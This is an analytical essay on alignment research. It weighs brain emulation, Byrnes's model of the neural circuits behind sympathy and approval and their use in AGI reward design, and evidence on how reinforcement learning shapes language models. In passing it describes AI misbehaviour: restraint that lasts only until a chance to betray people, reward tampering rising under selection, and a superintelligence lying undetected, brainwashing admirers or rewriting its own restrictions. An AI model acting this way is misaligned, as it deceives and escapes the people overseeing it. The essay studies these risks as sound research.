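Emulation researchers hope to shorten the work by inferring what they can't measure. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that measurement alone won't be enough. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once in enough detail to distinguish individual cells and spikes. They expect that such detailed recordings will probably never be possible in humans, for physical and ethical reasons. Wiring is easier to map because researchers can study dead tissue for as long as they need.

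Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to start with the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, which are small enough to measure thoroughly. Researchers would record each animal's neural activity, stimulate individual neurons to see what they affect, and then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. They would use these data to learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure, and would use the predictions to fill in models of mammalian brains. The best precedent is a 2021 study of mouse cortex, which found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Benson-Tilsen replies that strength is only one electrical property and doesn't reveal how a neuron changes over hours or days.

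A team that couldn't infer some parts of a brain emulation could use machine learning to adjust them until the whole model performed well. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would weaken the main reason for trusting an emulation. Many different mechanisms could make a model perform well, and few would match the human ones. He imagines a program that is just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as nonhuman learning rules take over. In the experiments that Mineault and colleagues reviewed, brain data had improved models' skills but not their values, which fits this worry.

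Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a system that matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the processes that cause them. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what its writer's brain was like. An emulation with gaps filled by learned components would fall in between, and it would be hard to tell how much of it worked like a human brain.

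Current work involves a lot of guessing. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University that had as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, and ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show a single cell. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and noted doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful. A model trained this way may be closer to the diary than to an emulation.

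How brains learn is the hardest gap for emulation research to close and the one that matters most for safety. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay that is sceptical of emulation for other reasons, says scientists largely understand how neurons respond from moment to moment but not how those responses change with experience. Most existing models leave learning out, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a memory. Small errors in the learning rules could matter a lot, as the effects of antidepressants and lost sleep suggest. According to the essay, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a changed personality.

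An emulation project therefore faces an awkward choice. It can stop at a snapshot that doesn't learn, which Benson-Tilsen thinks would be about as useful as a modern language model, or it can work out how human neurons learn, which Flourish would like to know.

### What defenders of emulation reply

One commenter under Benson-Tilsen's post answers that any sensible project would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then a small primate before trying a person, and would test each program against the real animal. This would give researchers clear evidence of progress, which is hard to get in AI alignment. The commenter doubts that a mouse emulation could run out of control, and thinks that even a chimpanzee that somehow became superintelligent would be safer than a scaled-up language model. Copying neurons also wouldn't necessarily explain them. Researchers can already see every activation in a language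 model, but this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence.

The plan resembles the one in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which deliberately omits ethical and social questions. Emulation researchers would learn from the plan whether their own program was safe, but Benson-Tilsen is concerned about what somebody else would do with it. Another team could copy the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it without understanding it, much as developers train language models now.

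The commenter also argues that leaks hardly matter when AI companies are improving their systems so quickly without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen responds that an emulated person could rescue people from AI only if they could do something important that AI can't already do. In that case, the project would have put a new ability into a computer, and others could take it.

The dilemma overlooks the possibility that an emulation might be valuable because people could trust it. An emulated person no cleverer than existing AI could still oversee it well. But *Will whole brain emulation matter* estimates that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run and would think at most five times as fast as a human. These figures are rough, and the author used an AI model to help make many of them. If they are even close, a company that wanted trustworthy overseers would do better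 to hire people.

Whether an emulation can be trusted also depends on whose brain it copies. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a true emulation, unlike an AI designed from scratch, would have human values because it would be human. Salamon's plan to choose suitable people assumes that engineers can copy a particular person, but Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. There may then be no individual whose character could be checked in advance. Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped emulation would help align AI, and he is now less certain that it would. Another commenter doubts that even a perfect copy would be safe, since powerful people have often treated weaker ones badly.

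Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. He thinks connectomics alone may be helpful, though he is much less convinced of this than Byrnes. A snapshot emulation that doesn't learn might turn out to be both easy and useful. If Flourish or a rival had already discovered the brain's learning algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have little left to reveal and could reasonably race to finish. A single project that leaked nothing could also work in principle, but he considers such secrecy implausible over the many years the work would take.

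### Why Byrnes expects understanding to come first

Byrnes agrees with the main conclusion. If someone told him only that they planned to do emulation research, he would guess it was harmful, though he would want to ask more questions. His reasoning differs because he thinks nobody can emulate a brain without understanding it.

Byrnes compares emulating a brain to running the 1972 video game Pong on a modern computer. He says that even the fastest computer couldn't run the game in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine, but a programmer who knows how the game works can simply rewrite it. A brain has far more detail than Pong, including gene activity, signalling molecules and cells other than neurons, and nobody could simulate it all. Researchers would have to decide which details matter, and to do that they must know what the brain is computing. Byrnes expects that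 by then they would know enough to write a brain-like learning algorithm with nobody's memories in it, and that somebody would do so before the emulation was ready. Even if a complete map of a human brain were already on a hard drive, he hopes at best that the emulation would be ready at about the same time as the algorithm. The emulators might still have to translate a person's memories into a form that suits computer chips, perhaps with losses.

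Benson-Tilsen thinks a company could profit from an emulated piece of brain that nobody understands, so he expects the harm to start early. Byrnes isn't worried about crude copies because he expects them to contain at most what an animal or person already knows, and language models are already very good at using existing knowledge. He thinks the danger comes from understanding how a brain works out something new. On his view, the net effect of the research would stay near zero until researchers understood that, and then become sharply negative. A detailed model of how one kind of neuron fires would alarm Benson-Tilsen more than Byrnes, while a discovery about how the cortex learns would alarm them both.

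Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes also disagree about how far to trust anyone's judgement of a particular project. Benson-Tilsen points to funders who paid for work they thought would help with safety, but which sped up AI development. He compares them to buyers at a used-car lot who know there is probably a good deal but can't tell which car it is. Byrnes calls this an overreaction and would rather examine each proposal, because some knowledge, such as how to design a reward function, is rarely needed to build AGI and so won't appear unless someone works on it deliberately. Benson-Tilsen doubts that research so far removed from the workings of intelligence could solve alignment.

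Their different forecasts for AGI widen the disagreement. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. He would therefore give up very little of that time for a small chance of progress on alignment. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is over 20 years away below 50% and doesn't expect the world to stop basic AI research, so he is willing to accept a small risk of speeding up AGI for a project that is likely to teach people something important about aligning it.

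## Whether the reward signals behind human kindness can be found and copied

Byrnes's plan to give AGI human-like social drives depends on finding out how the brain makes other people's happiness rewarding. The reward would also have to keep working in a machine far more capable than the people it is meant to care about.

### How an innate circuit could recognise a sad friend

Suppose Ana hears that her friend Ben has lost his job, and the news makes her unhappy. Her knowledge of Ben, jobs and sadness is in her cortex, in patterns of activity that her brain learned during her life. According to Byrnes, these patterns aren't labeled, and the one that means "Ben is sad" differs from brain to brain. Ana's genome was fixed before she met Ben, so it can't specify which pattern her hypothalamus should respond to. AI researchers call a version of this the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience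 of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) says he had been stuck on this problem since 2019 and proposes a solution.

Some people think the brain doesn't need a special mechanism to produce kindness. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a by-product of learning, and that a brain that has learned to dislike its own sadness will also react to other people's sadness because the two are similar. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that this simulation produces a weak drive to give others what they want. If either idea is right, a brain-like AGI would acquire some kindness without anyone programming it in.

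In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as anyone knows who likes feta and dislikes tofu. Ordinary learning would therefore remove accidental empathy. Let P be the feeling that Ana's brain predicts for her when Ben is sad, and F the feeling she then has. A simple learner updates its prediction like this:

P ← P + η(F − P)

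Here η is the learning rate. Say P starts at −0.8 because sadness has always been unpleasant for Ana, but nothing bad happens to her when Ben is sad, so F is 0. If η is 0.1, P rises to about −0.1 after she has seen Ben sad twenty times. Ana would still know that Ben was sad, but she would hardly mind.

Byrnes's solution must stop this unlearning. It starts with crude innate detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, footsteps and touch. The face detector seems to respond to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. When any detector fires, it switches on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is another member of the same species.

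A learned predictor, one of the Thought Assessors, can then switch on the flag in situations the detectors can't sense, much as people feel nervous when told there is a spider behind them. So thinking of Ben can switch on the flag even when he is in another city.

Other predictors learn to read Ana's own feelings from the activity in her cortex, but only while she is paying attention to her own body. When the flag comes on, it turns her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Ben. The predictors still read this activity and signal displeasure, but η is now zero, so Ana's own contentment doesn't correct them.

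The hypothalamus now has two signals it can use without any information about Ben or jobs. One indicates that Ana is thinking about another person, and the other indicates displeasure. Together they mean that somebody else seems unhappy.

Two more quantities determine the reward. The first is whether the person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the second is physiological arousal, which rises when an encounter feels important. A simple formula captures the relationship Byrnes describes:

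r = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is arousal. If p is −0.8, f is 1 and a is 0.5, Ben's bad news gives Ana a reward of −0.4. If Ben were her enemy, f would be −1 and the same news would give her a reward of +0.4, so she would enjoy it.

### Sympathy, approval and their side effects

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on who the other person is and what they are thinking about.

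| | The other person seems a friend | The other person seems an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| They are thinking about something else | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good |
| They are thinking about you | Approval reward: their good opinion feels good | Provocation reward: annoying them feels good |

The same circuit also produces approval reward. The detectors respond strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says hello, which is when that person is almost certainly thinking about you. So when the circuit detects that they are pleased, they are often pleased with you, and you learn to want more of that.

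Sympathy reward trains people to help their friends and, on Byrnes's account, makes principles such as "prevent suffering" feel right. It also trains people to avoid the sight of suffering. Ana can end her discomfort by finding Ben a job, but it is easier to think about something else. Byrnes lists four other ways she can stop or weaken her sympathy: she can stop seeing Ben as a person, see him as an enemy, decide he doesn't matter, or persuade herself that he is fine. Research on dehumanisation supports at least one of these. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues report in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can lead people to dehumanise other groups.

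Sympathy can also be too strong. A person who cared only about others' pleasure would slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops people from doing this, because they want others to think well of them and have absorbed the norm of respecting other people's wishes.

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes much of ordinary social life to approval reward. It makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Because the reward generalises to thoughts, people can get a little of it by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes suspects many people do this thousands of times a day and that pride comes from it. Someone who is proud of being honest has a reason to tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying.

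The same reward encourages flattery, sugar-coating and fights over who gets the credit. It can also make a group care intensely about something arbitrary, such as a style of jeans. Powerful people like to surround themselves with admirers, and their subordinates feel a strong pull to admire them.

Byrnes wants to leave the two hostile rewards out of an AGI, which a programmer could do by fixing f above zero. He isn't certain this would work. The circuit detects other people's feelings using machinery trained on the agent's own feelings, so an agent that never felt spite might be bad at recognising it in others.

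### What experiments show about the circuit

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and how predictors extend them. He is much less confident about the friend-and-enemy circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. Marblestone and Payne note that researchers haven't mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

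There is good evidence that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control social behaviour in mice. When Dayu Lin and colleagues (2011) used light to activate neurons in one part of it, male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Virgin male mice normally attack pups, but when Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014) used light to activate a different group of neurons, the males groomed the pups instead. Destroying those neurons badly impaired parental care in both sexes. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) found two connected groups of cells in the hypothalamus, one active when a mouse is isolated and the other when it rejoins company. The mice required touch to satisfy their need for company.

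These experiments support the claim that social motives start in the Steering Subsystem. They don't test Byrnes's answer to the grounding problem, because a mouse can recognise a pup by smell and the company of other mice by touch. His circuit is meant for cases without such cues, such as hearing news about a friend in another city.

Experiments on helping come a little closer. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2015 study by Cristina Márquez and colleagues, in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 study by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed a trapped companion. In the 2014 study, rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one, and rats raised with a different strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. We would expect this if the brain learns whom to treat as a friend, which is mildly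 encouraging for anyone who hopes to raise an AI among humans. But Byrnes concedes that a much simpler mechanism than his circuit could explain the helping. For example, rats might squeak when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding.

Psychopathy is the best evidence that a person can be a capable learner despite having weak social drives. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopathic, or 1.2% when researchers used the standard clinical checklist. Genes seem to have a large influence on such traits. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Britain and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes.

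Byrnes suggests that the best-known kind of sociopath has chronically low arousal. In the formula, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces Ana's reaction to Ben's news from −0.4 to −0.04 and weakens approval by the same factor. Hunger doesn't pass through this circuit, so it would keep its normal strength. This fits the observation that some people understand others well but care little about them, which is some evidence against the view that learning alone produces empathy. But the twin study doesn't show that the difference lies in the reward. The same genes might affect attention or learning, and psychopathy also involves impulsiveness, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing one drive.

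Readers' own cases do not always fit the theory neatly either. One reader of *Social drives 2* reported almost no concern for others' distress but a very strong need for their approval. Byrnes can explain this in two ways. The circuit might fire mainly during eye contact and so train a desire for approval but little compassion, or the reader might have learned long ago to shut out a painful degree of sympathy. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that can attribute indifference to either too little sympathy or too much is hard to refute.

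Another reader objected that approval reward can sustain the punishment of rule-breakers but can't start it, because nobody expects to win approval by punishing a dishonest person until they have seen others approve of such punishment. Byrnes agreed and added an earlier stage, in which people start to see anyone who makes their lives worse as an enemy and get angry at them, and observers learn what the anger means. He admitted that he hadn't worked out in detail how a friend comes to seem like an enemy. A commenter on *Social drives 1* also questioned that switch, citing a survey in which 65% of respondents would spare an enemy combatant and 31% would not. Byrnes thinks people can alternate quickly between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend. An experimenter would need an independent way to tell which of the two was active.

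Simulations have so far tested an easier problem. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues penalised simulated agents for earning much more or much less than their neighbours. Groups containing such agents managed shared resources better. The programmers gave each agent the others' rewards as numbers. An AGI living among people would instead have to work out how they felt, which is the problem Byrnes's circuit is meant to solve.

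### From the brain to source code

Reinforcement learning researchers have written far more about how to maximise a reward than about what the reward should be. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that people think too narrowly about what a reward function can look like. Researchers already have a few ideas, such as rewarding curiosity or inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that human social instincts, which respond to thoughts as well as actions, seem to prove that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless.

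*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) tries to turn the theory into a design. It assumes that somebody has already built a powerful, ruthless, brain-like learner and that its programmers have asked what reward to write. Byrnes thinks they would first have to locate the AGI's concepts of human emotions. They could give the AGI emotions of its own and copy the brain's method, or let it learn about emotions from video and then search its world model for the concepts. He leans towards searching, although he doubts that reading the world model can by itself make brain-like AGI safe.

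The AGI would also need detectors for people, which ordinary image and speech recognition could supply. It would watch a lot of video, which could train sympathy, and talk to real people, which could train a desire for approval. Programmers would have one advantage over parents because they could choose whose approval the AGI found rewarding.

### Animals and the motive to look away

One of Byrnes's readers asked whether humans are instinctively nicer to others the more similar those others are to them. People care a good deal about each other, less about the mammals they farm by the billion, and not at all about microbes. If an AGI inherited that rule, it would be kind to other AGIs, but not necessarily to humans.

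Byrnes doubts that similarity determines which creatures people care about. Dogs can be friendly to goats, and people love elephants, probably because of their faces and the way they move. An engineer who used an image classifier as the detector could make an AGI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. Byrnes would tune the detector to people and leave the welfare of animals to people's wishes. He worries that an AGI could care about too few things or too many. An AGI that cared about teddy bears, for example, would spend resources on them that people needed.

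This answers the reader's question, but farm animals raise a harder one. Most people know that pigs can suffer, and many like pigs when they meet one, but they still buy bacon because they enjoy it and don't have to see the farm. Byrnes himself describes this motive to look away, and a better detector wouldn't remove it. An AGI whose projects were bad for people would have the same motive to avoid thinking about the harm. Byrnes says that humans sometimes resist this motive partly because they want to seem compassionate, so the plan depends on whether approval reward still works when the agent is much more powerful than everyone else.

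### Unchecked power

Byrnes argued with himself about power for a long time and presents the debate as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist thinks honesty depends on imagining this, which in turn depends on there being some chance of getting caught. A superintelligence could make plans with effectively no such chance. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

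The optimist replies that Byrnes is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right, yet worries about being caught in a lie even when nobody would mind it. So he fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

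The obvious way to test whether human kindness survives great power is to look at history. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who dominated Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One ruler with less than absolute power is weak evidence, and there are plenty of counterexamples. Defenders of the plan can say that engineers would copy an unusually decent person rather than an average one and would leave out envy and the drive for status. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he would be more or less content for Paul Christiano or Carl Shulman to have the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back. Neither man has ever held such power, so the prediction is untested even for the people its supporters trust most.

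Much of human decency may also come from outside the individual. *Alignment is social*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, describes getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. If courts, gossip and the need for allies account for much of people's good behavior, copying human drives into an AGI that isn't subject to these pressures would copy only part of what makes people behave well.

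Copies of the AGI could weaken approval reward further. A person whose friends disapprove of them can find new friends, and an AGI could similarly get approval by running more copies of itself. Programmers could prevent this at first by counting only the approval of particular humans. Byrnes notes that an AGI could eventually undo this restriction by modifying itself. He expects that it wouldn't want to, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

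### Getting the balance right

In a brain-like AGI with both rewards, sympathy would make it want more human happiness, while approval would make it want to be the sort of agent that respects people's wishes. Byrnes's pessimist fears that the desire for happiness will eventually override the desire to respect wishes, perhaps by changing social norms so gradually that no single step feels like a violation. The optimist answers that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it. He adds that very weak sympathy would have no effect and very strong sympathy would override every other motive, so some strength in between should be useful without dominating.

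That argument shows where to look for a good setting, but it doesn't show that one exists or that it would stay good. Suppose the AGI's pride in respecting people's wishes is worth 50 to it, and each unit of human happiness is worth w. It will force happiness on people whenever w times the amount it can produce exceeds 50. If it can produce 100 units, any w below 0.5 is safe. If new technology lets it produce a million, w has to be below 0.00005, which would leave it with little motivation to comfort one sad person. The safe range shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, and a test on a weak agent wouldn't reveal this.

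The numbers are invented, and the result depends on letting happiness add up without limit while pride stays fixed. Human sympathy doesn't add up like that, since few people feel a million times worse about a million victims than about one. A designer could copy this limit, and violating a million people's wishes could also count for more than violating one person's. One of the more important things a simulation could test is whether the circuit would provide such limits by itself.

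Byrnes hasn't resolved whether an AGI's social reactions should keep updating as it continues to learn. If they do, the AGI will eventually meet situations, such as new technologies, in which the training signal no longer means what its designers intended. If they don't, its understanding will keep changing until the wrong things trigger its old reactions. He leans towards continued updating, which is how humans work, and hopes that the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about.

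### Training an agent to value honesty directly

Copying human drives is complicated, so it might be easier to train an AGI to value a concept such as honesty. Programmers would show the AGI labelled examples of honest conduct and reward it while the concept was active. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that language-model developers already do something like this when they use one model to score another against a written constitution. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues more generally that an AI's motives don't have to resemble a person's as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real chance to go rogue. It acknowledges that an agent with long-term goals might still find a harmful strategy that its scruples permit.

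Byrnes regards this as a plausible start, but he doesn't know how to make the concept work in unfamiliar cases. For example, talking someone out of worshipping a god who doesn't exist matches some parts of the concept "helpful" and not others, so it isn't obvious whether doing so would be helpful. An AGI that kept inventing new technologies and ideas would face many such cases. The human plan has the same difficulty with "happy" and "friend". Its advantage is that people have lived with those motives for a long time and know many of the ways they go wrong.

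The *Notes* end up between the two approaches. Byrnes now wants an AGI that takes pride in being honest, and he compares two ways a person might come to take pride in knowing about wine. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then be proud of resembling them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for honesty, because seeming honest wins as much approval as being honest and is probably easier to learn. He prefers the second. An AGI that found confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful might come to admire people who work out the truth and share it, and then take pride in doing so itself.

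He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and would ask it how to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. He admits that the temperament is his own, calls the mechanism convoluted, and expects the plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks approval reward turns admiration for truthful people into pride in being truthful oneself. A second mechanism, "cross-talk" between different thoughts, may produce the same pride, but he is unsure how it works. He now doubts that it rests on a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, but if it does, a clever enough AGI would correct the mistake and lose this source of pride.

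One of Byrnes's commenters would rather give AI an extreme aversion to risk, which few people feel so strongly. Such an AI would accept a small, certain payment over gambling on a takeover, so people could hire it. Byrnes objects that an AI that values a small payment today above preventing a disaster tomorrow would also tell its employers whatever they wanted to hear, if that earned the payment.

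### What success would look like

The first convincing result would come from animals. Byrnes suggests starting with a detector that is easier to find, such as the one for faces, and tracing its outputs to the neurons that carry the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. If his circuit exists, experimenters should also find cells that respond to another animal's distress with a negative signal when the animal is a companion and a positive one when it is a rival. Silencing these cells should stop a rat from freeing its trapped cage-mate without affecting its hunger or how quickly it learns a maze. To rule out that the rat is only reacting to a sound, such as a happy squeak, experimenters would have to show that it also responds to something it had only learned to associate with its companion's distress, such as a particular light.

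Byrnes plans to study human personality next, which would be an easier way to test the theory. If people differ mainly in the strength of a few innate drives, those strengths should predict which traits go together. For instance, low arousal should weaken sympathy and approval in the same person but leave appetite unchanged. The theory would be more credible if he wrote down such predictions before looking at the data, because so far it has mostly explained things people already knew.

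To test this in AI, researchers would build a simulated agent that learned its world model from scratch and got its social reward from a version of the circuit, with no direct access to anyone else's reward. They would compare it with an otherwise identical agent without the circuit. To pass, the agent with the circuit would have to help others when nobody is watching, and keep helping after long experience has shown that their suffering does it no harm. It would also have to avoid the shortcuts that Byrnes predicts, such as looking away, drugging the others or surrounding itself with admirers.

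Researchers would then make the agent more capable and less dependent on its companions, one step at a time, without adjusting the reward. If the same setting of sympathy and approval kept working as the agent's power grew, the programme would have a strong case. If each increase in power needed a new setting, the human reward function would seem to work only among equals.

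## Whether language models are the safer alternative

Nobody yet knows how to give a brain-like AGI human kindness, so a funder might prefer that people keep building language models. That preference makes sense only if language models are safer. Byrnes thinks today's models are safer, but he doesn't expect their advantage to last.

### Restraint copied from human text

Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would get its abilities from search, while language models get theirs from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that when a language model takes a clever step in a difficult project, "99%" of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in a similar situation.

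This matters for safety because a model that copies people's skills also picks up their habits. Someone online who helps a stranger fix a bicycle is rarely doing it as part of a plan to harm the stranger. A model that learns to write such replies learns a kind of helpfulness that mostly lasts when circumstances change.

According to Byrnes, much of a model's behaviour after pretraining is decent, some is grumpy or incoherent, and a little is decent only until the model gets a chance to betray people. Training from human feedback removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate lasting decency from the temporary kind, because raters see the same polite answer in both cases. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks then rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share. He thinks developers are giving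 up some trustworthiness to gain competence, and he doesn't know whether better training could avoid that loss entirely.

Byrnes acknowledges that imitation never guaranteed good behaviour. Training text includes a lot of fiction, and models don't always generalise as people would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats before RL on checkable tasks became common.

His figure of 99% comes from a partly made-up example about a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network would produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and RL with automatic checks to 30%. Measured in doublings of this probability, imitation in pretraining supplies about 156 and the later stages about 8, so on these numbers imitation accounts for 95% of the improvement. That difference from 99% hardly matters when the inputs are guesses. The choice of measure matters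 more, because the last 8 doublings make the model useful to someone who needs the proof.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes cites three studies from 2025 to support his view. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@k. Pass@k measures how reliable a model is when k is 1, and what it can do at all when k is in the hundreds.

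RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model, one that has only been pretrained, solves each of two problems on 1% of its attempts. RL raises the success rate on the first to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model will almost certainly solve the first and never solve the second, so it averages 50%.

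Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. When the researchers read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

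Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the benefit of RL without further training. A base model gives every complete answer a probability. Their method favours answers in proportion to the fourth power of that probability, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so a program writes one answer, then repeatedly goes back to a random point, rewrites the rest, and uses the model's probabilities to decide which version to keep. The table shows the percentage of problems that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved.

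| Test | Base model | Resampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Programming | 32.9 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

The RL version had trained only on mathematics, which made it easier to beat at programming. Resampling also generated nearly nine times as much text, and Karan and Du tested it only on single questions. But it uses no reward, so if it worked on long projects, developers could have some of the benefits of RL without rewarding a model for success regardless of how it succeeded.

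In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step inside each trained model, such as checking a result or trying another approach, and found ways to trigger each kind in the base model. They then built hybrids in which the base model wrote the answer and signals from the trained model determined when to trigger each step. For four RL-trained models, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and trained models, although they steered only 5 to 12% of the tokens. For four models that had learned by copying a stronger model's worked answers, the hybrids closed only 11%. RL seems to have taught the RL-trained models when to use skills they already had.

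Learning when to do something can change a model's behavior a lot, though. A pretrained model has learned roughly how people commit fraud from the many accounts in its training data. Whether it commits fraud depends on when it uses that knowledge, which is the kind of thing RL appears to teach.

Byrnes measures RL's contribution differently in a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He says that if the base model usually finds the right answer somewhere in a thousand attempts, RL has contributed about ten bits of selection, compared with hundreds or thousands from pretraining. But the Spanish tutor that picked the best of 1,000 plans also used about ten bits. Assuming that tampering scored highest, its rate of tampering rose from 0.1% to 63%, although it had learned nothing new. When tampering does score highest, RL could therefore remove most of a model's restraint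 while adding very little ability.

### Contrary results and the growth of RL

Some experiments suggest that RL can also add abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a model with 4 billion parameters never fully solved in 128 attempts. After RL in several stages, the model solved all the test puzzles. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL study, in which prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.

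*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to both sides. A short period of RL mostly taught a small mathematics model to lay out its answers properly. The base model could already solve all 29 problems that RL had apparently fixed, given 64 attempts at each. Longer training then modestly improved its reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes that results conflict because RL adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training tasks are just beyond what the model can reliably do.

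These studies used small models and mostly short problems, so they are weak evidence about a frontier model that works on its own for a day. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RL methods of the time, and suggest that training agents over many turns might do more. Byrnes also says he isn't sure how far to trust papers from outside the leading companies.

The companies publish little about how they divide their training budgets. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes one case where RL used about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, and predicts that the share will grow. In experiments with models of 50 to 680 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the most efficient share for RL rises with model size, from about 20% to 28%. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training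 Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

Some companies have gone much further. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed that it used more computing power on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the underlying model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training produced all the improvement users noticed over 18 months.

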